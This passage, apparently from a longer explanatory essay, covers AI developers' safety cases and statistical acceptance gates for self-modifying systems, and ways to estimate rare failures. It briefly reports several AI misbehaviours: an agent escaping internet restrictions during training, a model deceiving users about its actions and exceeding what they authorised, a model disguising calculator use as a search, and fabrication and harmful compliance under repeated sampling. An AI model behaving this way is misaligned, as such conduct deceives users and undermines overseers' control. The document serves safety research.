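OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September apply the idea to the reinforcement learning stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts: training that doesn't reward cheating, containment in isolated test environments, and live monitoring that can automatically pause a run before it does harm. These are meant to support a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.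 The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not deployment.

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month, after an agent got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the same month. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model deceived users about its actions more often than its predecessor and went further beyond what they had authorised. OpenAI kept the existing model in service and planned to train the same base model again, so it lost time but few of the gains.

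By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of its process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. It also said that frontier training should run without live internet access. The reviews limit the risk of each step. If each approved run still had an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, twenty runs would have an 18 percent chance of at least one, so the reviewers would also need to limit the total risk.

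Stopping alone puts a developer at a disadvantage, as Conitzer's game suggests. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards. It proposed shared capability thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model reliably. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

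Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not specify the first threshold, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer who ignored it. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. In the game with overlapping risks, a standard that nobody can check does little to raise x, each party's confidence that the other will hold back.

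Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, instead proposes giving public agencies or licensed testers the legal power to block training or deployment, according to Diario TI. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. That wait would allow at most about four to six such generations a year. At that rate, if each generation had a 1 percent chance of ruin, the yearly risk would be about 4 to 6 percent. Waiting slows the buildup of risk, but it makes each generation safer only if the time is used to find dangerous models and fix or reject them.

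## Testing a modification before adopting it

A pause is useful only if someone uses the time to test the next version. An acceptance gate is a test that a candidate must pass before it replaces the incumbent. Designing one is hard because test results are noisy. Suppose the grid's operators run the incumbent and a candidate on 100 simulated days, and the candidate does better on 55 of them. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has an 18 percent chance of doing at least this well. If the system proposed one useless edit a month and the operators accepted any candidate that did better on at least 55 days, they would install about two useless edits a year.

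### From control policies to medical software

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an early test of this kind for systems that learn to make decisions. The method estimates how a new policy would perform from records of an old one, giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. If the old controller cut off customers in a fifth of all storms and the new one would do so in two fifths, each recorded cutoff counts double. The method then calculates a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance and returns the policy only if this bound exceeds a level set by the user. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The estimate is valid only if conditions stay the same and the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one prefers. For example, if the old controller never rerouted power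 in a storm, its records contain no evidence about how well rerouting would work.

Repeated updates can do harm even when each one passes a sensible test. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Regulators often accept a new treatment if it is "non-inferior", meaning worse than the old one by no more than a small margin. Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 90 percent of cases and the margin is 1 percentage point. Twenty updates that each lose 0.9 points could all pass, leaving the program right in only 72 percent of cases. Feng and colleagues call this gradual deterioration "bio-creep". Comparing each update with earlier approved versions, not just the latest, makes the decline visible. According to Wu and colleagues, one of Feng and colleagues' policies also limits the probability of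 ever approving a bad update, however many the manufacturer submits. Under that policy, approval becomes harder to get with each later update.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to require a new submission for many changes to an approved medical device, a poor fit for software that learns from new data. Since a December 2022 change in the law, it can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, the methods and criteria for testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new submission, but still needs one for anything outside the plan. It therefore commits to the test before anyone has seen the results. This does not by itself prevent bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approved updates, because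 a plan could still compare each update only with the one before.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues replaces the proof required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with statistical evidence, which supports a weaker claim. A candidate has to beat the current version on average, on a score and a set of tasks chosen in advance. The test does not show that adopting the candidate now is better than continuing to search.

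The system may first propose any number of edits and screen them on development data using little compute. It then picks one and freezes everything that could affect the comparison: the candidate, the incumbent, the score, the method for sampling test tasks and the acceptance rule.

Next, the gate reserves an error allowance for the test. The operators have chosen a lifetime error budget δ, the total probability of wrong acceptances that they will tolerate over all modifications, and test number k receives a share α_k. One valid schedule is the one that earlier rationed the risk of ruin:

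α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ at 5 percent, the first test is allowed at most a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly accepting a candidate, and the tenth at most 0.045 percent. The gate permanently records each test's share of δ before revealing any results. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their shares, so crashing and restarting does not let the system repeat a test without using another share.

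The gate then runs both versions on the same freshly drawn tasks. Pairing them in this way means that an unusually hard day counts against both. One way to judge the results is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets a fraction b of it on the candidate at every trial. If X_i is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on trial i, and lies between −1 and 1, the gambler's wealth after n trials is

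(1 + bX₁) × (1 + bX₂) × … × (1 + bX_n)

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate therefore accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 1/α_k, which is 40 at the first test and 2,200 at the tenth. With b at 0.2 and a full point for every win, the fastest way to reach the threshold is 21 straight wins at the first test and 43 at the tenth.

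Because the error guarantee holds no matter how often the operators check the results, they can look at any time and stop as soon as the candidate passes. A conventional test allows only one look, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Someone who checks such a test after every trial and stops at the first favourable result will accept useless candidates far more often than the nominal error rate.

If the candidate passes the gate, it replaces the incumbent, and the system bases its next proposal on the new version. Otherwise the incumbent stays. The system that makes the proposals must not be able to change the gate, its test data or its record of the budget.

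### Why wrong acceptances stay within the budget

Take the k-th test and suppose that its candidate is no better than the incumbent. The test is built so that the chance of accepting such a candidate is at most α_k, whatever happened in earlier tests. If the candidate really is better, accepting it is not an error. Either way, test k leads to a wrong acceptance with a probability of at most α_k. As with the risk of ruin, the total probability is at most the sum of the separate ones, so

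P(at least one wrong acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

The tests do not have to be independent, which matters because each candidate builds on previously accepted versions. But each test must be valid given everything known when the system chose the candidate. If the system has already seen the test tasks, it can propose an edit that happens to suit them, and the probability of error can then exceed α_k.

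If δ is 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every edit the system ever adopts is a real improvement and that the system's true score never falls. This holds only while the scoring method and the mix of tasks stay the same and only accepted edits change the system. For example, an edit that passed when tested on winter demand may be harmful in summer.

By contrast, suppose a gate allows a 5 percent chance of error at every test and has no lifetime error budget. If the system proposed 40 useless edits and the tests were independent, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 87 percent.

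The guarantee says nothing about whether useful edits get through, and a gate that rejected everything would satisfy it perfectly. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is large enough for a simple test with one look:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/m))²

μ is the true average gain and m is the acceptable chance of missing it. For a gain of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a 10 percent chance of missing it, the first test needs about 59,000 paired trials, the tenth 92,000 and the hundredth 126,000. The shrinking budget therefore raises the cost only slowly. Smaller gains raise it much faster, since half the gain requires four times as many trials.

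If the operators cannot run more trials as the budget shrinks, the gate may eventually stop accepting anything. Wu and colleagues prove this for tests that limit how strongly the evidence can favour a candidate. The chance of accepting even a good candidate is then at most a constant times α_k, and because the α_k have a finite sum, the expected number of acceptances is also finite. For a test with 512 trials, the constant is so large that the theorem cannot be used to estimate when progress would end. The result is still a reason to plan for more evidence per test over time. Restarting the budget instead would cancel the original guarantee.

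### Experiments with the gate

Wu and colleagues first tried the gate on a problem small enough that they knew every right answer. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals, and its score was the share of curves it got right to within a set tolerance. The system could set the number of intervals to any of seven values between 8 and 64. They did 2,000 runs at each of two tolerances, with 40 rounds of proposals per run.

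The experiment compared four rules for adopting a modification. "Screening only" adopted any candidate that did better on eight trial tasks. "Per-test" added a full confirmation test with a 5 percent chance of error in each round. The Statistical Gödel Machine used the same confirmation test but limited the total chance of error to 5 percent across all rounds. The fourth rule rejected every candidate.

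| Tolerance | Rule | Runs with a non-improving change | Final score | Paired trials per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Per-test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject all | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Per-test | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
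| 0.0001 | Reject all | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, 76.5 percent of the screening-only runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement, and all of those runs adopted at least one change that did harm. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no such error in 2,000 runs, which suggests a true error rate below about 0.2 percent. It used 8.9 times as much evidence as screening, but its final score was less than two points higher. At the stricter tolerance, screening made no errors either, so the extra evidence brought no benefit.

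These results support confirming a candidate on fresh data, but they do not show that a lifetime budget is better than an ordinary 5 percent test. Per-test confirmation was just as free of errors and used slightly fewer resources at both tolerances.

The budget did reduce errors in a second set of experiments, which used invented candidates whose gains were positive, zero or negative. In four settings with 2,000 runs each, between 3.35 and 3.95 percent of the per-test runs adopted a non-improving change, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 percent of the runs with the budget. But nearly all the adoptions it prevented were of changes with no effect, and it also blocked useful changes. Runs with the budget ended with lower utility in all four settings and used more evidence.

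| Largest possible gain | Final utility: per-test, budget | Useful edits adopted: per-test, budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.30, 1.25 | 5.4, 5.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.121, 0.031 | 1.3, 0.3 |

These are the two settings in which earlier successes did not affect later proposals. The pattern was similar in the other two. When gains were small, the budget reduced the system's progress by about three quarters.

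A candidate with a gain of 0.10 had only a 4.6 percent chance of passing the tenth test, partly because the gambler's stake was fixed. Such a candidate wins 55 percent of its trials here, and a gambler who stakes 20 percent of the money each time makes almost no long-run profit at those odds. But no test at that error level could have given the candidate more than a 14.6 percent chance with 512 trials, so a better betting scheme would not have helped much. Operators who expect small gains need more trials or a larger error budget.

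Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on a neural network that sorts photographs into 100 categories, using a reduced version of the ImageNet test. They trained the network for 90 passes through the data, made three copies and trained each for 20 more passes at a different learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. The gate compared the best copy with the original on 25,000 random draws from a pool of 49,968 images. It counted only the draws on which exactly one of the two was right, since the others don't show which is more accurate.

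| | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on development images | 11.7 points | 0.43 points |
| Only the candidate was right | 3,941 | 401 |
| Only the incumbent was right | 954 | 405 |
| Allowed error | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Decision | Adopt | Keep incumbent |

On 12,804 images not used in either decision, the first update raised accuracy from 65.4 to 77.4 percent. The second would have added 0.04 points. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computation, while training the three copies took 70 minutes, so testing a finished model can take little computation compared with training.

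The experiment was a single run with two decisions, and an ordinary 5 percent test would also have rejected the second update. It shows that the whole procedure can be carried out on a real learning system, but not how often the gate decides wrongly over hundreds of updates. Wu and colleagues also describe older training runs, on image recognition and a simulated moon landing, in which performance rose on average. They do not count these as certified improvements because the lower bounds on the gains stayed below zero.

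### A gate for agents that change their own test conditions

An agent that edits itself also changes the situations it will meet. A grid controller that starts to offer cheap power at night will soon face a different pattern of demand, so testing the change on the old pattern may give misleading results. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an architecture called SEA that is meant to account for this. The language model stays frozen, and the agent may edit only its harness and a small component that chooses between strategies.

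SEA's gate for harness edits runs both versions on the same tasks, as Wu's does, and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts a penalty for the shift that the edit causes:

lower bound on gain − ε · W₁ ≥ −t

W₁ measures how far apart the two versions' reward distributions are, and ε estimates how strongly changes to the agent alter the conditions it faces. The gate accepts the edit if the result is at least −t, where t is a small tolerance. If t is above zero, the gate can accept an edit that is slightly worse than the current version, and a long series of such edits could produce the same creep that Feng and colleagues found in medical software.

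SEA also divides the error budget differently, giving the k-th test a share proportional to 1/(k · ln²(k + 1)). The first test gets 61 percent of the total, compared with half under Wu's schedule, and every test from roughly the 55th onwards also gets a larger share than under Wu's. Sengupta points out that such a schedule is easy to get wrong. The shares must be divided by about 3.39 to add up to the budget, and dividing by 2, which looks natural, would make them add up to 1.69 times the budget.

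The mathematical parts of this gate come from published theorems, but Sengupta does not prove that the combination is safe when the agent generates its own proposals and alters its own test conditions. The penalty also depends on a reliable value of ε, which may not be available. There is little practical evidence that the gate works. Sengupta tested SEA on 52 software repair tasks, and on two strong models its other mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 and from 29 to 34, in single runs. Sengupta left the gate for harness edits out of these live runs because it took too long. The gains therefore came from better search for repairs within each task and don't show whether the gate can tell good edits from bad ones.

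### Two rules called "Two-Gate"

Two groups of researchers use the name "Two-Gate" for acceptance rules that guard against different mistakes. Cai and colleagues want to stop an agent from fixing its failures in ways that make it fail tasks it used to complete. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses its rule to keep an agent from becoming so flexible that good test results are meaningless.

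Cai's rule requires a minimum gain on the tasks that the incumbent fails, τ, and sets a maximum average change, d, on the tasks where it succeeds. Both estimates have errors, so the rule also requires a positive margin after allowing for them:

τ − e_F − (1 − Z + e_Z) × (d + e_R) > 0

Z is again the incumbent's failure rate. The possible errors are e_F in the gain on failed tasks, e_Z in the failure rate and e_R in the change on previously successful tasks. Suppose Z is 20 percent, τ is 0.05 and d is 0.04. If e_F and e_Z are 0.01 and e_R is 0.005, the margin is 0.05 − 0.01 − 0.81 × 0.045, or about 0.004, and the rule can accept a candidate. If e_R is 0.01 instead, the margin falls just below zero and the rule rejects every candidate. The operators would then need more test data to adopt anything.

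Over a series of updates, the error probabilities add up as in Wu's proof. If they sum to at most 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the agent's total improvement is no smaller than the sum of the margins. The operators have to collect new reference results after each adoption, because the incumbent has changed.

The rule also has a performance ceiling. Take an agent that completes 97 percent of its tasks, each scored 0 or 1, with d still at 0.04. To guarantee an overall gain, a candidate would have to gain more than 0.97 × 0.04, or about 0.039, on the failed tasks. Repairing every failure would add only 0.03. So even a perfect candidate that broke nothing could not pass. In general, the rule can validate an update only if the incumbent's average score is below

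1 − (1 − Z) · d

and measurement error lowers this limit further. Cai and colleagues get past the ceiling with a second rule, which subtracts the candidate's own measured losses on previously successful tasks instead of the largest change the first rule would allow. The perfect candidate loses nothing there, so it can pass if the measurements are precise enough.

A precise test needs more runs as the gap u between the agent's score and a perfect score shrinks. Cai and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of runs any reliable test needs grows at least in proportion to 1/u. Their own method works if the number of tasks and the number of runs per task both grow roughly as 1/u², so the total number of runs grows roughly as 1/u⁴.

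An experiment with data-science programming tasks generated 288 harness modifications and validated them on 48 tasks for each of four contexts. Only two passed. When the modifications were evaluated again on other tasks, with three runs per task, the estimates for about 95 of them met the target. Many of those may have met it by luck, but one rejected modification had strong support, with a gain of at least 0.056 at 95 percent confidence. Its original estimated gain on failed tasks was 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but the lower bound was only 0.038, so it was rejected for insufficient evidence. The target was also loose, allowing an average change of 0.50 on previously successful tasks. Meeting it guarantees an overall improvement only if the incumbent fails more than 90 percent of the time.

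Wang, Dorchen and Jin's rule is motivated by overfitting. If an agent can try enough different programs, some of them will do well on any fixed set of test tasks by chance. They measure the flexibility of a family of programs by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label every number above some threshold "yes" and the rest "no" can label a single number either way, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no", so this family has a VC dimension of 1. They prove that learning from a limited sample is reliable, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the family of all programs that the agent could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough, because a family containing a single fixed program has a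 VC dimension of zero, yet an agent that can move between all such families can reach every possible program.

Their gate therefore has a cap as well as a test. A candidate must belong to a family that the operators fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K. It must also lower the error rate on validation data by at least

2e + τ

where τ is the required improvement and e is the largest error that validation is likely to make for any program in the family. Because e covers all of them at once, the agent can use the same validation data for any number of edits, provided the operators set the family and the thresholds before looking at those data. Wang and colleagues thus need no shrinking error budget. Each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, so an agent with an error rate of 20 percent, in a family whose best member has 5 percent, can make at most 15 improvements of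 one point each.

The rule needs a large validation set at the start. The error e shrinks roughly as the square root of K/n, where n is the number of validation examples. Leaving out constant factors, a family with K = 100 needs about a million examples to bring e down to 0.01. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so a large language model would need an impossible amount of data. The rule is more practical for small, well-defined choices, such as choosing among a few hundred controller settings. It also assumes that the data always come from the same source and the agent cannot loosen the cap.

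| | Cai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | Enough gain on tasks the incumbent fails | Large enough drop in validation error |
| Second condition | Little change on tasks where it succeeds | Candidate stays within a family of limited flexibility |
| Mistake it guards against | Repairs that break other tasks | Good results by chance after many attempts |
| Main limitation | Blocks all progress near a perfect score | Needs too much data for large models |

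Neither rule replaces the other. A grid edit that lowered the average error could pass Wang's test even if it made the controller worse at something it used to do well. It could pass Cai's test on tasks the system had already seen many times if the operators ignored the requirement for valid data.

### When to stop the loop

The gates so far judge one candidate at a time. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, add a rule for ending a whole series of changes. A language model works on a task, receives feedback on its answer and tries again, for up to 20 cycles. The process stops as soon as one of these conditions holds:

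- quality has changed by less than 0.01 in each of three consecutive cycles;
- the estimated risk of falling back from the best result so far is above a threshold;
- the answer satisfies none of the constraints set for it;
- the model's answers have drifted too far from its first ones;
- the maximum number of cycles is over.

The drift index is a weighted sum of differences from the first answer in meaning (weight 0.38), the statistical spread of the answers (0.29), format (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and the threshold of 0.44 using human judgments on a few calibration tasks. Like comparing medical software with its earlier versions, measuring drift from the starting point reveals small changes that add up in one direction. But the index doesn't measure whether a change is harmful. A wrong first answer has to change a good deal to become right, and a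 system whose goals were wrong from the start can score well by not changing.

The rule estimates the risk of regression by fitting a straight line to past quality scores, predicting the next score and assuming that errors around the line are normally distributed. If the best score so far is 0.80 and a meaningful fall is 0.05, the risk is the probability that the next score will be below 0.75. With a predicted score of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.04, that probability is about 0.23. This is far below the risk threshold of 0.803 that Sahoo and colleagues report, so the loop would continue.

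In a test of the rule on 189 tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, average quality rose from 0.67 to 0.80 in programming and from 0.69 to 0.81 in mathematics, with no violated constraints. On questions that test truthfulness, it rose only from 0.68 to 0.70, with 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications. The emergency stop did not prevent these violations because it applies only when an answer violates every constraint at once. An operator who considers one fabrication unacceptable would need a stricter condition.

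The experiment also did not compare the results with the same loop run without the stopping rule, so it cannot show how much harm the rule prevented. Unlike Wu's gate, the rule has no guaranteed limit on the chance of a wrong decision over many cycles. It is better treated as a signal for people to inspect the system than as proof that the changes so far have been safe.

### An improvement in the mean

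Every guarantee in this section concerns an average. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs "does not bound catastrophic tail losses". The grid's edit B, for example, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collapse, but its expected net value is 7, against zero for the incumbent. B is therefore a true improvement by the standard of the Statistical Gödel Machine, and a gate that accepts it makes no error and uses its budget correctly.

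The amount of evidence needed depends on how the trials are scored. If the score reflects the full size of the collapse, the paired differences range from +12 to −4,988, and the simple one-look test needs about 12 million trials at the first error level to have a 90 percent chance of certifying B. If the operators instead record only which version did better in each trial, a collapse counts as one lost comparison. The binomial test that Wu and colleagues used for photographs can then accept B after six wins in six trials, which B achieves 99.4 percent of the time. This would certify B's share of trials won, but not its net value. Wu and colleagues warn against this kind of substitution because clipping or transforming a score changes what the test certifies.

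More data would not solve the problem, since the gate would still accept B after 12 million trials. If the operators added the tail penalty to the objective, B would lose to the incumbent at λ = 0.05. But the tail loss is not the average of a score over independent trials, so the paired tests described here cannot certify it as they stand. Any test of it also depends on observing collapses, which may never occur during testing.

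## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose edit B runs for 1,000 simulated months without a collapse. The operators can infer something about its failure rate from this, but less than they might hope.

### The rule of three

If a candidate fails with probability p in each independent trial, its chance of n clean trials is again (1 − p)ⁿ. An upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have a chance of only 5 percent:

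(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a candidate completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the operators can state with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 0.3 percent. A candidate that failed more often would have had at least a 95 percent chance of failing during the test.

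B's true failure rate is 0.1 percent, so the statement is correct. But it is too weak to justify installing B, because at 0.3 percent the expected loss would be 15 units, against a gain of 12. B has a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, and operators who took that record to mean a failure rate of zero would accept it. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 250 years of simulated operation, and B would have only a 5 percent chance of completing them.

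A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then repair the fault, the repaired version is a new candidate and its test count starts again at zero.

### Selection among tested candidates

Suppose the system proposes 20 edits that all have B's failure rate, and the operators test each one 1,000 times. About seven will finish without a collapse by chance, though they are as dangerous as the other thirteen. Operators who look only at these seven will see 7,000 trials without a collapse.

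Choosing an edit because it passed also undermines the confidence level. An edit with a failure rate of 0.3 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing every test. If the operators test 20 such edits, the chance that at least one passes every test is 64 percent, so they cannot claim 95 percent confidence that the edit they choose has a failure rate below 0.3 percent.

They can correct for this by dividing the 5 percent among the 20 candidates, which gives each 0.25 percent. Since ln 0.0025 is about −6, the limit becomes 6/n, and every candidate needs twice as many trials to reach the same limit. They usually need fewer trials if they pick one candidate by any convenient method and test it on fresh trials, ignoring the earlier ones. If that candidate fails, testing the next choice uses another share of the 5 percent.

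How much a clean record should reassure the operators also depends on which edits the system tends to propose. An edit that never causes a collapse is only 2.7 times as likely as one like B to get through 1,000 trials without a collapse. If the system proposes both kinds equally often, 27 percent of the edits that pass are like B.

### A two-part test

A gate that certifies only an average improvement can correctly accept B, so the operators need a second condition for the tail. They adopt a candidate only if

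- a lower confidence bound on E[G − L] is above zero, and
- an upper confidence bound on CVaR_q(L) is within a fixed budget.

The tail bound may look impossible to calculate without having seen a collapse, but it needs only a maximum loss M and an upper limit p on the failure rate. The worst distribution that fits these two facts has a loss of M with probability p and no loss otherwise. The earlier formula for an edit with one possible failure gives its CVaR, so for any candidate within these limits,

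CVaR_q(L) ≤ M · min(1, p/q)

With M = 5,000 and q = 1 percent, the rule of three gives these limits:

| Clean trials | Limit on failure rate | Limit on tail loss |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 100 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 10 |

A tail-loss budget of 100 thus requires about 15,000 clean trials. B has less than a one-in-a-million chance of completing that many without a failure. For the other condition, the same trials bound the expected loss at 5,000 × 0.0002 = 1 unit, so a candidate passes if the lower bound on its gain is above 1. With 95 percent confidence in each bound, the operators can be at least 90 percent confident in both. Under the shrinking error budget of the Statistical Gödel Machine, the requirement rises to about 38,500 clean trials by the tenth test.

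Edit C causes a local outage in one trial out of twenty, so it never has a clean record. The operators can assume that its loss is at most 20 in an ordinary trial and at most 5,000 in a collapse. The tail loss is then at most 20 + 4,980 · p/q, and C meets the budget after about 18,700 trials in which no loss exceeds 20.

These trials cannot confirm M, the worst possible loss. The operators have to limit it through engineering, for example with breakers that physically disconnect the region before a fault spreads. If M is 50,000 instead of 5,000, they need 150,000 clean trials, and if they cannot establish a maximum, no number of trials is enough.

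The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Suppose the operators build their 15,000 trials by replaying each of 300 recorded months of weather 50 times with small variations. If the weather alone determines whether the grid collapses, they have only 300 independent trials, and the limit on tail loss rises from 100 to 5,000.

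### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in aircraft software. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take an expected 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

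Repairing the software as faults appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the remaining faults are rarer after each repair, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

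The testing time required depends on the number of decisions as well as the target. If testers can run ten inputs a second, a program that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing, while one that receives an input every minute, like the grid controller, would need 1,900 years. Butler and Finelli considered even these figures optimistic, because slower systems usually do more work on each input.

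Littlewood and Strigini (1993) addressed the same kind of target in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, prompted by requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. They wrote that such requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. A clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and then sees n clean trials, the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. By the same calculation, ten years without a collapse would give only about an even chance of another ten.

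The argument reached a wider public with self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably their cars avoid deaths and injuries. The rule of three gives the lower end of this range. American drivers cover about 3 trillion miles a year, and about 32,000 people died on the roads in 2013, according to Fortune (2016). That is one death per 94 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to cover about 280 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. By 2016, no developer had logged more than 1.3 million miles.

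Counting a more common event reduces the number of test miles needed. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes, which would take only about a million miles, or 100 cars driving for a year. This works if seat belts and airbags still prevent the same share of crashes from becoming fatal. The grid's operators could count overloaded lines, but only if an edit doesn't change how often an overload leads to a collapse, as deleting a backup check would.

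### Simulated deployment

Standards for safety software still recommend statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends it most strongly at its highest integrity level, while also recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Practice has changed more because of software with millions of users, where developers can replay real use before a release and check their predictions afterwards.

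In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI predicted how often ChatGPT models would misbehave after release. They cut real conversations off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the results with the rates seen after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

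For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. They were better than that assumption where rates changed by at least half. The largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

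Even with better engineering, a simulation of one million conversations has a 90 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

### Importance sampling

Operators need fewer trials if they test dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then adjust the result for how rare those conditions are. Suppose ice storms occur in 1 percent of months and a collapse can happen only during one. If 150 trials in ice storms produce no collapse, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2 percent on the failure rate in ice storms. Over all months, the limit is 0.01 × 2 percent = 0.02 percent. Reaching the same limit by testing months at random would take 15,000 trials without a collapse.

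The saving depends on the claim that collapses happen only in ice storms. If a heatwave can also cause one, the 150 trials say nothing about it. In general, importance sampling multiplies each observed failure by

probability of the conditions in real use / probability of the conditions in the test

The average of these weighted failures is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, provided the test includes every condition in which a failure is possible. A common safeguard is to draw some trials from the ordinary mix of conditions.

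Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used test results to learn which inputs were likely to cause failures. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered strongly around particular values. On one problem, about 82 percent of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their method starts with uniform sampling, then in the next round more often samples the values that appeared in failures. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate.

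The method adjusts its sampling based on the failures it finds, so a round with no failures leaves the sampling unchanged. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and problem with too few failures for an estimate, which are the cases most like a power-grid collapse.

A language model can also give a harmful answer to a question it usually refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of them when it gave its most likely answer, but it complied with 74 percent at least once in 10,000 attempts. To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from that version, and reweighted them to match the original model. If a harmful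 answer has a probability of 10 percent in the unsafe version and 0.01 percent in the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

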